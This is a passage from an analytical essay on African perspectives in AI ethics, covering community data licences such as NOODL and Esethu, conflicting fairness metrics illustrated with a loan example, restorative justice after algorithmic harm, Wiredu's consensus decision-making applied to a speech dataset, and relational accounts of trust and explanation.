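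Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026) applied the NOODL licence in January 2026 to radio clips from northern Uganda, all in English so far. The Institute of African Digital Humanities' *Bulu-TTS-Dataset 1.0* (2026) applied it in February to recordings of one man speaking Bulu, a language of Cameroon. The licence had therefore been applied to at least two datasets by April, when Tarkowski, whose report the Mozilla Foundation commissioned, described it as a single licence applied to a single dataset. Other community projects prefer a standard licence. Mozilla Data Collective's *NaijaVoices (Lanfrica Labs)* lists Nigerian language datasets under a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use, wherever the user lives.

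The Esethu licence, which Rajab and colleagues modelled partly on NOODL, lets anyone use the data for non-commercial purposes. Companies need a commercial licence, which they must pay for unless their headquarters are in Africa or their largest shareholding is African. All proceeds must go towards producing more data in isiXhosa or another African language. The first dataset has ten hours of isiXhosa from eight speakers, who Rajab and colleagues say received a fair rate for their work. Training an existing speech-recognition model on it reduced the share of words the model got wrong from 35.6% to 31%.

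Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from ten hours of recordings to 893 within a year. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to create and grows by 20% a quarter. If new recordings cost as much per hour as the original ones, that revenue would pay for fewer than two extra hours in the year, so the projection must depend on other assumptions and is not evidence that the licence can fund itself.

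Neither licence guarantees the community a role in governing the data. Under Esethu, the people who curated the data remain its stewards. Under NOODL, the dataset's provider chooses the benefit, and Tarkowski notes that the licence does not include the community decision-making its designers envisage. The Dholuo speakers had a say because the organizers gave them one. To have a lasting say, a speakers' council would need to be the provider itself or have a contract with the provider.

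### Objections to community licences

Restrictions can slow down the African researchers they are meant to help. Someone who combines several datasets has to reconcile their terms, and under NOODL has to verify a recipient's location before sending data to a high-income country. CIPIT's summary defines the favoured user as a citizen and resident of a developing country, which seems to exclude a Kenyan student in London, whereas Okorie and Omino refer to users "in or from" Africa. Chinese technology companies, however, are exempt from the duty to provide benefits because China is not a high-income country.

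Okorie and Omino concede that another licence adds to the confusion and that owners may be unable to trace people who break its terms, so the burden falls mainly on honest users. But having no suitable licence can also keep data from researchers. Rajab and colleagues describe a project that translated more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, but could not release them because no African-centred licence would have benefited the people who created them. Esethu's division seems better than NOODL's here, because it leaves research free everywhere and charges only businesses.

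A language may also have no agreed representative to set the terms or receive the money. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (Smart, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2024) points out that languages may lack agreed boundaries or even names. Colonial borders divided Hausa speakers between Nigeria and Niger, so a council in one country could hardly license the language for both. The people who contribute data may not represent all speakers of a language either, since even the careful Dholuo project recorded nobody over 60.

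A community licence covers particular recordings, not the language, so anyone else who speaks it can make a rival dataset and give it away. In late 2025 a team with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation released African Next Voices, which has 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. African Business lists Dholuo among them. If African Next Voices has looser terms than NOODL, a firm that dislikes NOODL's conditions can use that dataset instead. The community's bargaining power depends on offering something others lack, such as rare dialects, better transcripts or speakers willing to keep correcting the model.

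### Data without computing power

Even if Africans fully controlled their data, most of the AI industry would still be elsewhere. *An Introspective Look at the African AI Landscape* (Nigatu, September 2026) reports on a workshop at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual African conference on machine learning. Nigatu, who helped organize the workshop, concludes that efforts at "sovereignty" mostly target data, while the problems extend to computing power, storage, funding, policy and economic return. Participants wanted AI to bring direct economic gains to communities. Nigatu calls it "borderline theatrical" merely to include African languages in a large data collection.

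The work on these licences has itself relied on foreign organisations. Rajab and colleagues used isiXhosa recordings to improve a model from Meta, and Meta and the Mozilla Foundation helped to fund Okorie and Omino's work on NOODL. If the 40,000 speakers owned every recording but had no servers, they would probably have to rent computing power from a foreign firm, and part of any revenue would again go abroad.

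Workshop participants disagreed about how to change this. Some pointed to the progress of China and India, where governments invested heavily in AI. Others answered that this growth had human and environmental costs, and that African developers should have time to build more slowly, around community values. Nigatu also reports a call for African businesses to replace Western funders, though African investors may want a return just as much.

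A community licence such as NOODL can help a little, because it lets the provider ask for computing access or joint work instead of cash. The speakers' council should ask for these and a share of the revenue before it bargains over the price of a recording. A fee would be spent within a year or two, but local engineers with access to computers could go on improving the model and sell services of their own.

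## Fairness beyond equal error rates

With access to computers, the speakers' engineers could sell other services, such as a model that helps the district's bank decide who gets a small loan. Suppose members of a minority who farm in the hills complain that the model turns them down too often. Their complaint falls under algorithmic fairness, the study of when an automated decision system treats people or groups justly. Most researchers in this field start from definitions of fairness that an engineer can check by counting. Advocates of relational ethics think other questions should come first.

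### Three definitions that conflict

Call the townspeople group A and the hill farmers group B. Let Y = 1 mean that an applicant would repay a loan and D = 1 mean that the model approves her. P(D = 1 | A) is then the share of group A that the model approves. Three common definitions of fairness are:

- Demographic parity: both groups have the same approval rate, so P(D = 1 | A) = P(D = 1 | B).
- Equal error rates: the model wrongly refuses the same share of repayers in both groups, so P(D = 0 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 0 | Y = 1, B), and wrongly approves the same share of non-repayers, so P(D = 1 | Y = 0, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, B).
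- Equal precision: the same share of approved applicants repay in both groups, so P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B).

Suppose 100 people from each group apply, and the model approves 80% of repayers and 20% of non-repayers in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Repayers approved | 40 | 16 |
| Non-repayers approved | 10 | 16 |
| Total approved | 50 | 32 |
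| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates and the precision are not. Even a perfect model, which approved everyone who would repay and nobody else, would approve 50 townspeople and only 20 farmers. If p is the share of a group that would repay, the approval rate of the model in the table is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), and its precision is 0.8p divided by that rate. Both depend on p, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. When p differs between groups, a model with equal error rates has equal approval rates only if it approves repayers and non-repayers equally often, which makes it useless, and it has equal precision only if it never approves a non-repayer.

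The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled black people high-risk more often than white people. The company that sold it replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto connect ProPublica's complaint to error rates and the company's reply to calibration, which is related to equal precision. Both claims could be true because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

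The bank could satisfy a different definition of fairness, but some farmers would be worse off. To approve 50 farmers, it would have to lend to 18 more, and only four of the farmers it now refuses would repay. At least 14 of the new borrowers would therefore default, and they could lose their livestock. To reach 80% precision among farmers, the bank might approve only ten, of whom eight would repay. It would then refuse 12 of the 20 farmers who would have repaid.

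In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) proposed comparing individuals as well as groups. They define a fair system as one that treats similar people similarly, with similarity determined by a measure designed for the task. Choosing this measure is difficult because someone has to decide, for example, whether a farmer who repays a loan after each harvest is similar to a shopkeeper who repays every month.

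All these definitions are comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also discusses non-comparative complaints, in which a person objects that she was not treated as she should have been, regardless of how others were treated. If a bank refused everyone, its approval and error rates would be equal across groups, but its applicants could still complain.

The formulas also don't explain why 50 townspeople would repay but only 20 farmers would. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* describes a bank whose algorithm approves fewer members of a minority only because they have lower incomes, fewer assets, less education and worse credit histories. These disadvantages result from discrimination in schools, housing and jobs. Some people would call the algorithm unbiased because it predicts repayment accurately, while others would call it biased because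 it adds to an existing injustice.

### What Birhane asks before anyone chooses a metric

Birhane (2021), in *Algorithmic injustice*, argues that data scientists too often treat injustice as a technical fault that they can fix once and for all. Birhane deliberately offers no list of solutions, but proposes that designers start with the people a system is likely to harm most, and ask what the system is for, who benefits from it and who suffers.

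Birhane also wants engineers to examine how their categories arose. In the loan example, "would repay" might mean paying within 30 days, because the bank wrote its rules for shopkeepers with a steady income. Farmers earn most of their money at harvest. If 50 of the 100 farmers would repay within six months, much of the difference between the groups comes from the 30-day deadline. The bank could offer loans due after the harvest, and the three definitions of fairness would no longer have to conflict. An engineer who accepted the label and adjusted the error rates would miss this solution.

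Sometimes the right decision is not to build a tool at all. Birhane asks whether a supposedly unbiased tool would still serve to punish, watch or harm people. If facial recognition software recognized dark faces better, police who use it to track protesters would track black protesters more effectively, so equal accuracy could harm them more. In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) also argue that "debiasing" a dataset can create the illusion that a problem is solved and discourage people from addressing its causes. They analysed 526 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences and found that most considered harm to marginalized groups only superficially.

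Metrics are still necessary alongside these questions. Birhane's own evidence includes a study that compared error rates and found that software for detecting pedestrians made more errors with dark-skinned people. A farmer who is refused a loan can't know whether the bank refuses reliable farmers more often than reliable townspeople. Birhane acknowledges that some harms may be invisible to both designers and communities.

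It can also be unclear who is most affected. The four reliable farmers whom the model refuses want the bank to lend more freely, while the 16 farmers who will default would be better off without a loan. All 20 belong to the same marginalized group. Someone still has to weigh the two kinds of harm, and the group's experience of injustice does not determine how to do so.

### How much of this comes from African thought

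Ubuntu has a small part in Birhane's article. Birhane lists it among relational approaches, quoting Mbiti and referring to Menkiti, and complains that the makers of the Linux system took its name without its meaning. But Birhane says that Afro-feminism and enactive cognitive science inform the main principles. The main source for Afro-feminism is the American sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, who holds that lived experience is the most reliable guide to oppression. Birhane also cites Sarojini Nadar, a South African scholar who describes stories as "data with soul". Enactive cognitive science, which holds that people come to know the world by engaging with it and with each other, comes mainly from European and Latin American researchers.

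Others reach similar conclusions without drawing on ubuntu. *Not all biases are bad*, an article on machine learning in radiology, uses a theory of relational justice to argue that even a technically unbiased algorithm is unjust if its purpose undermines equal respect among patients. In *Against Relationality*, a critical response to Birhane, St Johns notes that social critics have complained about a mechanized, mathematical West for more than a century.

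Birhane's questions are therefore compatible with ubuntu but do not depend on it. *Relational Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2022) gives ubuntu a more prominent place, alongside feminist philosophy, and likewise concludes that designers should focus on asking the ethical question instead of solving ethical problems. African communal ethics adds more through its claims about what people owe each other. Metz, for example, attributes to many Africans the judgement that it is wrong to distribute wealth by individual rights instead of need. A bank that accepted this judgement would have a reason to design loans for the farmers even if they had no complaint of unequal treatment.

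### Research on fairness in African settings

Fairness researchers usually compare groups that American law protects, such as races and sexes. *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues, 2024) reviews the literature and proposes a list of "axes of disparities" that matter for health AI in Africa. Three distinguish African countries from Western ones or from each other: colonial history, national income and country of origin. Others apply within countries, including ethnicity, language, religion, skin tone, literacy and whether someone lives in a town or a village.

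Asiedu and colleagues then tested the list on the general public and on experts. In November 2023 a survey company questioned 672 members of the public in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda. The team also surveyed more than 50 experts in machine learning, health and policy, and interviewed about 30 of them.

For each item on the list, 52% to 90% of the experts thought it very or extremely likely to make an AI tool perform differently for Africans. Most members of the public did not expect such tools to work differently for them, although 18% to 36% did, depending on the item. Of the items, the public most often expected colonial history to make a tool work worse.

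The disagreement was sharper on colonialism itself. In the interviews, 57% of experts said its history affects the use of AI in former colonies. Only 9% of the public saw a definite link between AI and colonialism, while 36% thought there might be one and 55% saw none. South Africans were the most likely to see at least a possible link, at 61%. An Ethiopian expert pointed out that Ethiopia had never been colonized, and a Ghanaian expert blamed corrupt leaders for the lack of resources.

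Asiedu and colleagues suggest that experts may have read more about the subject, and that interviews draw out fuller answers than surveys. Their public sample also left out the people with most to lose, because participants needed a secondary education, good English and some familiarity with AI. Birhane recommends putting the testimony of the most affected people first. The results are hard to use that way, because the survey did not reach those people and most of its respondents disagreed with the experts who speak about colonial harm.

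Colonial history is also difficult to turn into a metric. Everyone in Kenya lives in the same former colony, so a Kenyan hospital cannot compare error rates among its patients by colonial history. It could instead look at the divisions that colonial rule left behind. One expert described how colonial powers favoured five or six of Zambia's 72 ethnic groups, whose regions people still consider better educated. A Zambian hospital could use the usual formulas to compare error rates for patients from those regions with error rates for other patients. Asiedu and colleagues leave building their attributes into existing methods for later work, so they have so far addressed only which groups to compare and why.

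Access to a tool can matter more than its accuracy. Suppose software that reads chest X-rays detects 90% of tuberculosis cases among both urban and rural patients. If 80 of every 100 urban people with the disease get an X-ray, but only 30 of every 100 rural people do, the software finds 72 of the urban cases and 27 of the rural ones. Auditors of the software would still find equal error rates. Asiedu and colleagues note that imaging machines in Africa are scarce and concentrated in cities, so the example is realistic.

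Amugongo and colleagues (2023) proposed ubuntu ethics as a way to make health AI more equitable. *Reframing Justice in Healthcare AI* also presents ubuntu as a guide for AI in African healthcare, and covers ecological and socioeconomic concerns as well as ethical and legal ones. On an ubuntu view, the rural patients without X-rays belong to the community that the hospital serves, so the hospital cannot call its system fair by counting only the people who arrive. A theory of distributive justice would support the same conclusion, since it concerns everyone with a claim to care. These proposals broaden what fairness covers more than they change how to measure it.

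*Alignment Debt* (2025) quantifies burdens that error rates leave out, those that badly fitting AI systems impose on users in Kenya and Nigeria. If a nurse in Lagos has to repeat a question three times before a voice assistant understands her accent, its final answer may be as accurate as the one a nurse in London gets at once. Counting only wrong answers would hide her extra work. A designer could instead compare how much effort users in each group need to get one useful answer. This measure is promising, though someone could arrive at it without knowing about ubuntu.

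### Restorative justice after an algorithm does harm

A better metric may protect future applicants, but it does not help people whom a system has already wronged. Restorative justice involves both those who caused a harm and those who suffered it, and aims to repair the harm more than to punish the offender. Its modern forms owe much to Māori and Mennonite practice. In Southern Africa people associate it with ubuntu, largely because of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission. Applied to algorithms, it means that those responsible acknowledge what happened, repair the loss and restore the victim's standing among other people.

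In 2019 black healthcare providers in South Africa complained that medical schemes, which insure patients, were unfairly accusing them of fraud. Daniels (2025) reports that the schemes often withheld payment for their claims. According to Daily Maverick's *Probe finds evidence of racial discrimination against black healthcare providers* (2025), an official panel found evidence that the schemes' systems for detecting fraud, waste and abuse discriminated against black providers between 2012 and 2019.

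The panel relied on risk ratios, which measure how many times as likely one group was as another to be found guilty. These ratios compare outcomes, as demographic parity does. The panel could not compare error rates because nobody had an independent record of who had committed fraud. The panel's chair, Tembeka Ngcukaitobi, called the ratios "highly probable indicators of discrimination" but not scientific certainties, Cape Argus (2025) reported. The schemes' industry body rejected the findings as "fundamentally flawed" and warned that they would encourage fraud, according to Khumalo in *BHF rejects report, denies racial bias by medical schemes*.

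Suppose one of the accused was an honest doctor. She had to dismiss her nurse while a scheme withheld her money, and her patients heard that she was a cheat. A fine would punish the scheme and might deter others, but the money would usually go to the state. Retraining the model would help the next doctor. A restorative response would require the scheme to tell her patients and colleagues that the accusation was false, pay what it owed her and the cost of the delay, and delete the finding from her record. It could also give doctors' associations a say in how schemes investigate claims.

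A mistake is easier to repair when it is discovered quickly. *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* recounts how exam-monitoring software flagged a university student for cheating during the Covid-19 lockdown. Her professor gave her a failing grade and reported her. She appealed, and within days the professor apologized and she got her grade back. Her video about it drew more than three million views on TikTok in two weeks and resonated with other uneasy students. The apology did not help those who still had to take exams under such software.

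In the South African case, nobody can tell from a risk ratio which doctors were innocent. To find out, the schemes would have to reopen individual cases, which takes money and requires records they may no longer have. They would also have to admit the wrong, which their industry body denies. Restorative justice works badly when the more powerful side can refuse to take part, so courts and regulators have to be able to compel that side to take part. Parliament of South Africa (2025) announced that its health committee would draft recommendations for legal changes to make medical schemes more transparent and accountable.

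Acknowledgement without enough repair can also add to the injury. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission recommended six years of payments to apartheid's recognized victims, but the government gave most of them a single grant of R30,000, far less than recommended. A company might similarly find it cheaper to apologize than to fix its software. According to Medical Brief, when the South African health minister briefed the committee in July 2025, he did not know whether the schemes had changed their algorithms since 2019. For algorithmic harm, restorative justice should therefore be in addition to retraining and, where a company was reckless, a fine.

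### A lender that judges people by their contacts

Relational ethics seems to face a difficulty when a company takes relationships into account for its own purposes. Suppose the lender that collected the market trader's 400 contacts also uses them to score her. She has repaid every loan, but the lender refuses her another because her two brothers and several neighbours have defaulted. It could appeal to ubuntu to defend this, arguing that if a person's relations are part of who she is, they are part of what it should assess.

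The defence relies on the identity claim, which describes what a person is and doesn't imply that anyone may hold her responsible for her brothers' debts. On the achievement claim, she should be judged by how she treats other people. She may have become poorer because she helped her brothers, and that help would count in her favour.

Many communities use personal ties to support lending. Members of a village lending group choose each other, know what they are guaranteeing and can help someone who falls behind. The trader, however, never agreed to answer for her contacts, and they don't know that their missed payments affect her score. The easiest way for her to improve it is to delete her brothers' numbers. A system that rewards people for abandoning relatives in trouble damages solidarity in Metz's sense, which is a good reason to reject it even if its predictions are accurate.

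The lender may also have caused some of the defaults. If it charged her brothers 15% a month, it made their loans harder to repay and then counted their defaults against her. *Precision justice* discusses the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's proposal to evaluate how institutions produce risk instead of assessing only the risk of individuals. An auditor who followed this proposal would examine the lender's interest rate before the trader's contact list.

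A liberal would condemn the score too, because it penalizes her for what other people did. The two views differ more when the lender uses only her own record. If she missed one payment because she paid for her sister's funeral, a score based on individual behaviour would rate her as less reliable, whereas her neighbours might trust her more. A relational ethic gives the lender a reason to ask why she missed the payment and to offer her more time. But it doesn't show that she will repay the next loan, and a lender that ignored the risk of default could run out of money to lend.

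Relational ethics also can't settle whether to ban all use of phone contacts in lending. A young woman with no credit history might get her first loan only because her friends repay theirs. If a ban excluded many people like her, a better rule would let applicants name a few guarantors who agree to vouch for them, and forbid lenders to search the rest of their phones. To choose between these rules, a regulator would need data on how many people each would exclude, how many borrowers would default and how high interest rates would go.

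### Choosing a metric and looking past it

Existing metrics could detect much of the harm that the contact score does. An auditor could divide reliable borrowers into those whose contacts mostly repay and those whose contacts mostly default, then compare the share of each group that the lender refuses. If it refused 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, the difference would show the penalty for having contacts who default. This is a standard error-rate calculation, but few auditors would think to compare these groups unless they already suspected that the lender was penalizing people for their ties.

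Scholars have not yet derived a fairness metric from Ubuntu. A designer could try to build one, perhaps by measuring how far a system strengthens or weakens people's relationships. But a lender could count calls and messages much more easily than loyalty or care, and the trader's calls might rise sharply in the week that debt collectors began to threaten her. Such a metric would also require the lender to monitor her relationships even more closely.

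Ubuntu gives limited help in choosing among existing metrics. Solidarity directs attention to what each mistake does to people's lives. When a clinic screens for tuberculosis, a missed case can kill the patient and infect her family, so the software should miss an equally low share of cases in every group. When a government gives out school bursaries that nobody has to repay, equal approval rates have more appeal, especially if past discrimination explains why one group has worse marks. For the bank, equal approval rates would push more farmers into debt. These choices seem right, but a utilitarian who counted the same harms would probably make most of them too.

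The relational approach is most useful for decisions made before a metric is chosen and after a failure. In the loan example, it leads the bank to question the 30-day deadline, consider the farmers' needs and compensate those it wrongly refused. These changes answer Afrika Techno Policy's objection that writers on ubuntu rarely show how it alters a decision. But in an interview that the Berkman Klein Center publicized in 2020, Mhlambi accepted that a process that seeks fairness and consensus will always be slow. The bank would have to bring townspeople, reliable farmers and farmers at risk of default into the same discussion, and they may still want different things afterwards.

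## Consensus and trust as standards for building AI systems

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu thought people can decide together even if they still want different things after a discussion. He proposed consensus as an alternative to majority rule in African governments, but software developers could use the same method.

In *Democracy by Consensus*, Wiredu separates agreement about what is true or right from agreement about what to do. His method requires only the second, which he calls decisional consensus. When discussion leaves people divided, they can stay deadlocked, follow a minority, follow the majority or compromise. In a compromise, everyone gives something up and accepts a plan that perhaps nobody thinks ideal. Wiredu adds that people can't compromise on beliefs this way. If one delegate thinks a speech model gets 10% of words wrong and another thinks it gets 30% wrong, they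 should test the model rather than settle on 20%.

Wiredu's main example was the Ashanti, an Akan people. Ani (2018), in *The Question of Immanence in Kwasi Wiredu's Consensual Democracy*, quotes his description of their councils. Each lineage chose its head for seniority, wisdom, civic responsibility and persuasiveness, and the heads governed the town together. Towns sent representatives to divisional councils, which sent representatives to a national council, and each level decided by consensus.

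Under majority rule, the losers have no part in the decision. Wiredu recalls that an Athenian assembly convicted Socrates by roughly 280 votes to 220. If the same 220 people lost every vote, they would in effect have no vote. In a consensus, every participant shares in the decision, and a majority may sometimes give way to a minority.

A consultation can exclude people even when nobody votes. In participatory design, the people who will use a product help to design it, but their involvement can range from a single meeting to shared control. A company that invites speakers to a meeting, writes down what they want and then decides alone has given up no power. On Wiredu's model, the company could not go ahead until the speakers had accepted the plan.

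### Pressure, elders and delay

Ani (2021), in *Ideal and Non-ideal Deliberation*, describes how the need for consensus can lead people to give in to the most powerful participants, to the majority or to the group's wish to stay united. The resulting agreement can hide this pressure, whereas a vote at least shows how many people were outvoted. Ani proposes appointing a devil's advocate to challenge the majority's assumptions. He also considers dishonesty a greater threat than disrespect, because powerful people are usually polite. The speech company's negotiator, for example, could be courteous at every meeting while concealing a plan to sell the model to the police.

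The Nigerian philosopher Emmanuel Chukwudi Eze doubts that argument alone produced the traditional agreements. Eze (1998), in *Demokratie oder Konsensus?*, points out that an Ashanti king held a sacred office connecting the living with their ancestors, although Wiredu attributes the king's political influence to persuasive ideas. If people agreed partly because they shared a religion, a country with many religions can't expect the same result. Eze also suspects that consensus could hide patronage, and notes that modern dictators have appealed to it.

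Bernard Matolino defended Wiredu's proposal in *A Response to Eze's critique of Wiredu's consensual democracy*, arguing that it has more appeal than Eze admits. According to Ani, Matolino also argued that lineage heads tended to cooperate because of the ties between their lineages. Ani replies that modern African states contain many ethnic groups without a common ancestry. Matolino later became more critical, concluding in *Consensus as democracy in Africa* (2018) that the case for consensus weakens under scrutiny of how democratic it is.

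Wiredu argues that ethnic division is a reason to adopt consensus, because a small group can lose every election under majority rule. He mentions Switzerland and Belgium as modern states that come close to consensus. His argument is a good one for why divided countries need something better than majority rule, but it doesn't show that they could reach agreement. He is more convincing on how to stop dictators from claiming to govern by consensus. He would require a free press and let citizens form any political association they liked, so a ruler who banned opponents could not make that claim.

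Choosing representatives partly by age favours elders, whose authority can add to the pressures towards conformity and patriarchy that critics associate with the ideal of harmony. Wiredu would also give seats to bodies such as trade unions, farmers' councils and professional associations. This would bring in some younger people, though the leaders of these bodies may also be fairly old.

Wiredu concedes that consensus is much harder to reach than a majority, and says it requires patience, respect for others and a belief in dialogue. Ani quotes him as saying that the Ashanti knew majority decisions were easier and still rejected them. He explains that consensus aims at reconciliation, which a majority vote may not achieve. That aim may justify months of discussion about a constitution, but it is a weaker reason to delay software that a clinic needs now.

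### Deciding which dialects a speech model should serve

Suppose the speech company will pay for 200 hours of new recordings. Of the 40,000 speakers, 24,000 use the town dialect, 12,000 the river dialect and 4,000 the hill dialect. Tests suggest that the model needs about 40 hours of a dialect to be useful to its speakers. The town's delegates want all 200 hours. The river delegates want to divide them by population, which would give the hill dialect only 20 hours, too few for a useful model. The hill delegates want equal shares because their dialect is dying out.

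The speakers first have to decide who takes part. Each dialect could send five delegates, including at least one young person and one from a local association, such as a farmers' cooperative. If seats were allotted by population, the hills would have only one or two of the 15 delegates, who would find it hard to hold out against the rest. The company must also accept the plan, because it is paying, but it shouldn't choose the delegates or chair the meetings.

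The delegates then have to define agreement. On Wiredu's account, they need a plan that everyone can accept. After several meetings they might settle on 100 hours for the town, 55 for the river and 45 for the hills. Even then, the town's delegates may still believe that each group's hours should reflect its size, and the hill delegates that a dying dialect should come first. Silence shouldn't count as agreement. The delegates should take the plan home to discuss it, and then each should privately tell someone the company doesn't employ whether they accept it.

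The minutes should record each doubt, who raised it and what would reopen the question. A hill delegate might accept 45 hours but write that the model will probably fail for older speakers. If a test after six months shows she was right, the council should discuss the plan again.

Agreeing on a plan of action can't resolve every disagreement. *On agreed actions without agreed notions*, another of Ani's articles, warns that some issues depend so heavily on values that no group decision can be neutral, and that differences people hide may become dangerous. Some hill speakers may regard their speech as a separate language. A transcriber who spells their words the town's way takes a side, so the delegates should argue about spelling openly before recording starts.

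Finally, they need a rule for deadlock. Ani quotes Wiredu as allowing a majority vote in rare cases of intractable division. Here the prospect of a vote could prevent agreement. Suppose the company immediately records 40 hours in each dialect, and after three months all 40,000 speakers vote on how to divide the remaining 80. The town's delegates could wait, win the vote and end up with 120 hours instead of 100. If only the delegates voted, the river and hill delegates could wait and share the 80 hours.

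A better rule would be to record 40 hours in each dialect and hold back the other 80 hours until the delegates agree. Every dialect would get a usable model in the meantime, and all three would gain more from the compromise than from deadlock. The company would have to set the money aside in advance. Otherwise, it could lose patience and end the discussion.

### Trust as a moral relationship

Even after the delegates agree on a plan, they have to trust engineers whose work they can't watch. Under the European Union's "Trustworthy AI" framework, a system is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and technically robust. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, object that this treats trust as a property developers can build into a system and auditors can certify. Drawing on ubuntu, they define trust as a moral relationship in which each side accepts some vulnerability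 and has duties to the other. The people who rely on a system expect its developers to act with goodwill, and the developers must try to meet that expectation.

Their design method centres on long-term collaboration with communities and has four principles:

- Communitarianism: the system should benefit everyone in the community, especially marginalized people, and they should help to set its goals.
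- Respect for others: developers should respect each person's dignity and seek the community's consent as well as the individual's.
- Integrity: developers should do what is right even when no law requires it, and should admit and repair their mistakes.
- Design publicity: developers should explain from the start what the system is for, how it works and why they designed it that way.

Amugongo and colleagues apply these principles to each stage of software development, from setting goals to deployment. In one scenario, a team builds software that advises doctors on antibiotics. Patients, doctors and pharmacists help define success, for example as fewer inappropriate prescriptions without longer delays in treatment. They also help choose the data and decide what a useful explanation would contain. Once the software is in use, a dashboard shows doctors how often it fails. If a bad recommendation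 harms a patient, the team has to acknowledge the failure, investigate it and repair the damage.

The other scenario is an AI tutor. They would reject a tutor meant to replace teachers, even if it taught well, because it would cut pupils off from the people who help them grow up. This is the clearest case in which their theory changes what a team builds, since a developer who cared only about test scores might replace the teachers.

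Nobody has tried the method in either setting. Amugongo and colleagues call it a theoretical model and say it lacks metrics for evaluating trust. Measuring trust alone would not be enough, because patients can trust a bad system. A trial would have to check whether people trusted the software more when it gave good advice than when it gave bad advice.

Mutual vulnerability is their most distinctive idea, but they don't work out what it requires of developers. A patient who takes the wrong antibiotic may die, while the developer may lose nothing. To make the relationship more equal, the hospital could withhold part of the developer's fee until the software has worked safely for a year.

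In an earlier study, *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025) surveyed 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries and worked with AI, studied it or took a professional interest in it. Many put communal relations above individual freedoms and said that the communities they grew up in guided their values. Respondents trusted AI less when it used data about people. But 90% had university degrees, and most had links to one of two workshops on trust and AI, so the results may not apply to the patients and farmers whom AI systems affect.

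According to the survey, translators render "trust" in Tswana as *tshepa*, the expectation that others will behave responsibly, and in Yoruba as *gbekele*, which means dependability. The Tswana word fits the relational account well. The Yoruba word could apply to an object, such as a bridge. Many respondents also spoke of reliability, though often in a relational sense.

### Whether people are owed an explanation

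In 2018, Floridi and colleagues added a fifth principle, explicability, to the four principles of biomedical ethics. It requires that people be able to understand how an AI system works and know who is responsible for it. Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman, of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, ask whether AI researchers in Africa should adopt the principle, given the continent's history of outsiders imposing their values. They conclude that it can contribute to the responsible development of AI there. Their popular article *Should we trust machines?* argues that inclusion has to begin with choosing the values and defining what counts as ethical AI. On that view, Africans should receive explanations of AI systems and also help decide what those explanations are for.

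An explanation may be accurate but useless to the person who receives it. The Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a tool that assesses creditworthiness in a society where people mostly use cash. If the tool explains a refusal by referring to credit transactions, a market trader who has never had a bank account may learn nothing about what she could do differently.

Cornelius Ewuoso, a bioethicist at the same university, has studied how opaque AI systems affect trust between doctors and patients. In *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care*, Khan and Ewuoso (2024) discuss "black box" AI, whose reasons neither doctor nor patient can understand. If such a system recommends a blood transfusion for a Jehovah's Witness, whose religion forbids it, the patient can't find out whether the system took her beliefs into account.

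Khan and Ewuoso identify three gaps when a doctor relies on an opaque AI system. The doctor can't pass on information she doesn't have, the patient therefore can't make an informed decision, and nobody may be responsible for a harmful recommendation, since the doctor neither controls the system nor knows which factors it used. The last point seems overstated, because a hospital that chooses to use an opaque tool can accept liability for it, as it might for a faulty scanner. The other two gaps would remain even if the hospital accepted liability.

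In a 2023 article, Ewuoso argued that trust is mutual in African communitarian thought. As Amugongo and colleagues summarize his argument, the person who trusts needs to believe that the other will act in her interest and try to do what she expects, but doesn't need to be certain of the other's ability. They say that Western accounts also require evidence of competence. Trust based on goodwill makes sense when a neighbour offers to help with the harvest, but it is dangerous with software that reads X-rays, because a well-meaning developer can still build an unreliable model.

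The disagreement is about what gives a system's developers and users the right to ask someone to accept its decision. One view is that they owe the individual affected an explanation, whatever their relationship with her. The other is that they earn her trust through a continuing relationship in which they show goodwill and answer for their mistakes. Most of these writers want both explanation and trust. Explicability includes accountability, and Amugongo and colleagues take Ewuoso's work to show that explanation is necessary but not sufficient. The views conflict mainly when someone treats one as a substitute for the other.

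Suppose the bank's model refuses a hill farmer a loan because it has counted her brother's debt as hers. If the bank explains this accurately but nobody there will discuss it, she knows about the error and can't get it corrected. If instead a loan officer she has known for ten years promises to correct any mistake, but he can't find out why the model refused her, the error still goes uncorrected. The bank therefore owes her an explanation even if she trusts the loan officer, and it also has to give him the power to change the decision.

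Doctors also seem to want both experience with a system and explanations of its output. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* reports that HIV clinicians said they would come to trust software if it agreed with sound clinical reasoning as they gradually used it alongside their own judgement. They also wanted to know why it had flagged a patient as high-risk. Testing software this way gives clinicians evidence of its competence that neither an explanation nor goodwill can provide, but patients and borrowers rarely get the chance to do so.

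### When nobody knows the developer

Many people will never meet anyone who built the systems that affect them. *AI and Its Shifting Roles in the Therapeutic Relationship* describes patients as having to trust programmers as well as doctors. The programmers' values and priorities guide the treatment, which brings back a kind of paternalism.

If the farmer's bank bought its model from a foreign company, an explanation would give her reasons she had no way to check, so she would have to trust the company's explanation as well as its model. Amugongo and colleagues warn that common tools for explaining a model's output after the fact can oversimplify or mislead people about the real basis of a decision. A right to an explanation also doesn't guarantee that anyone nearby can act on her complaint.

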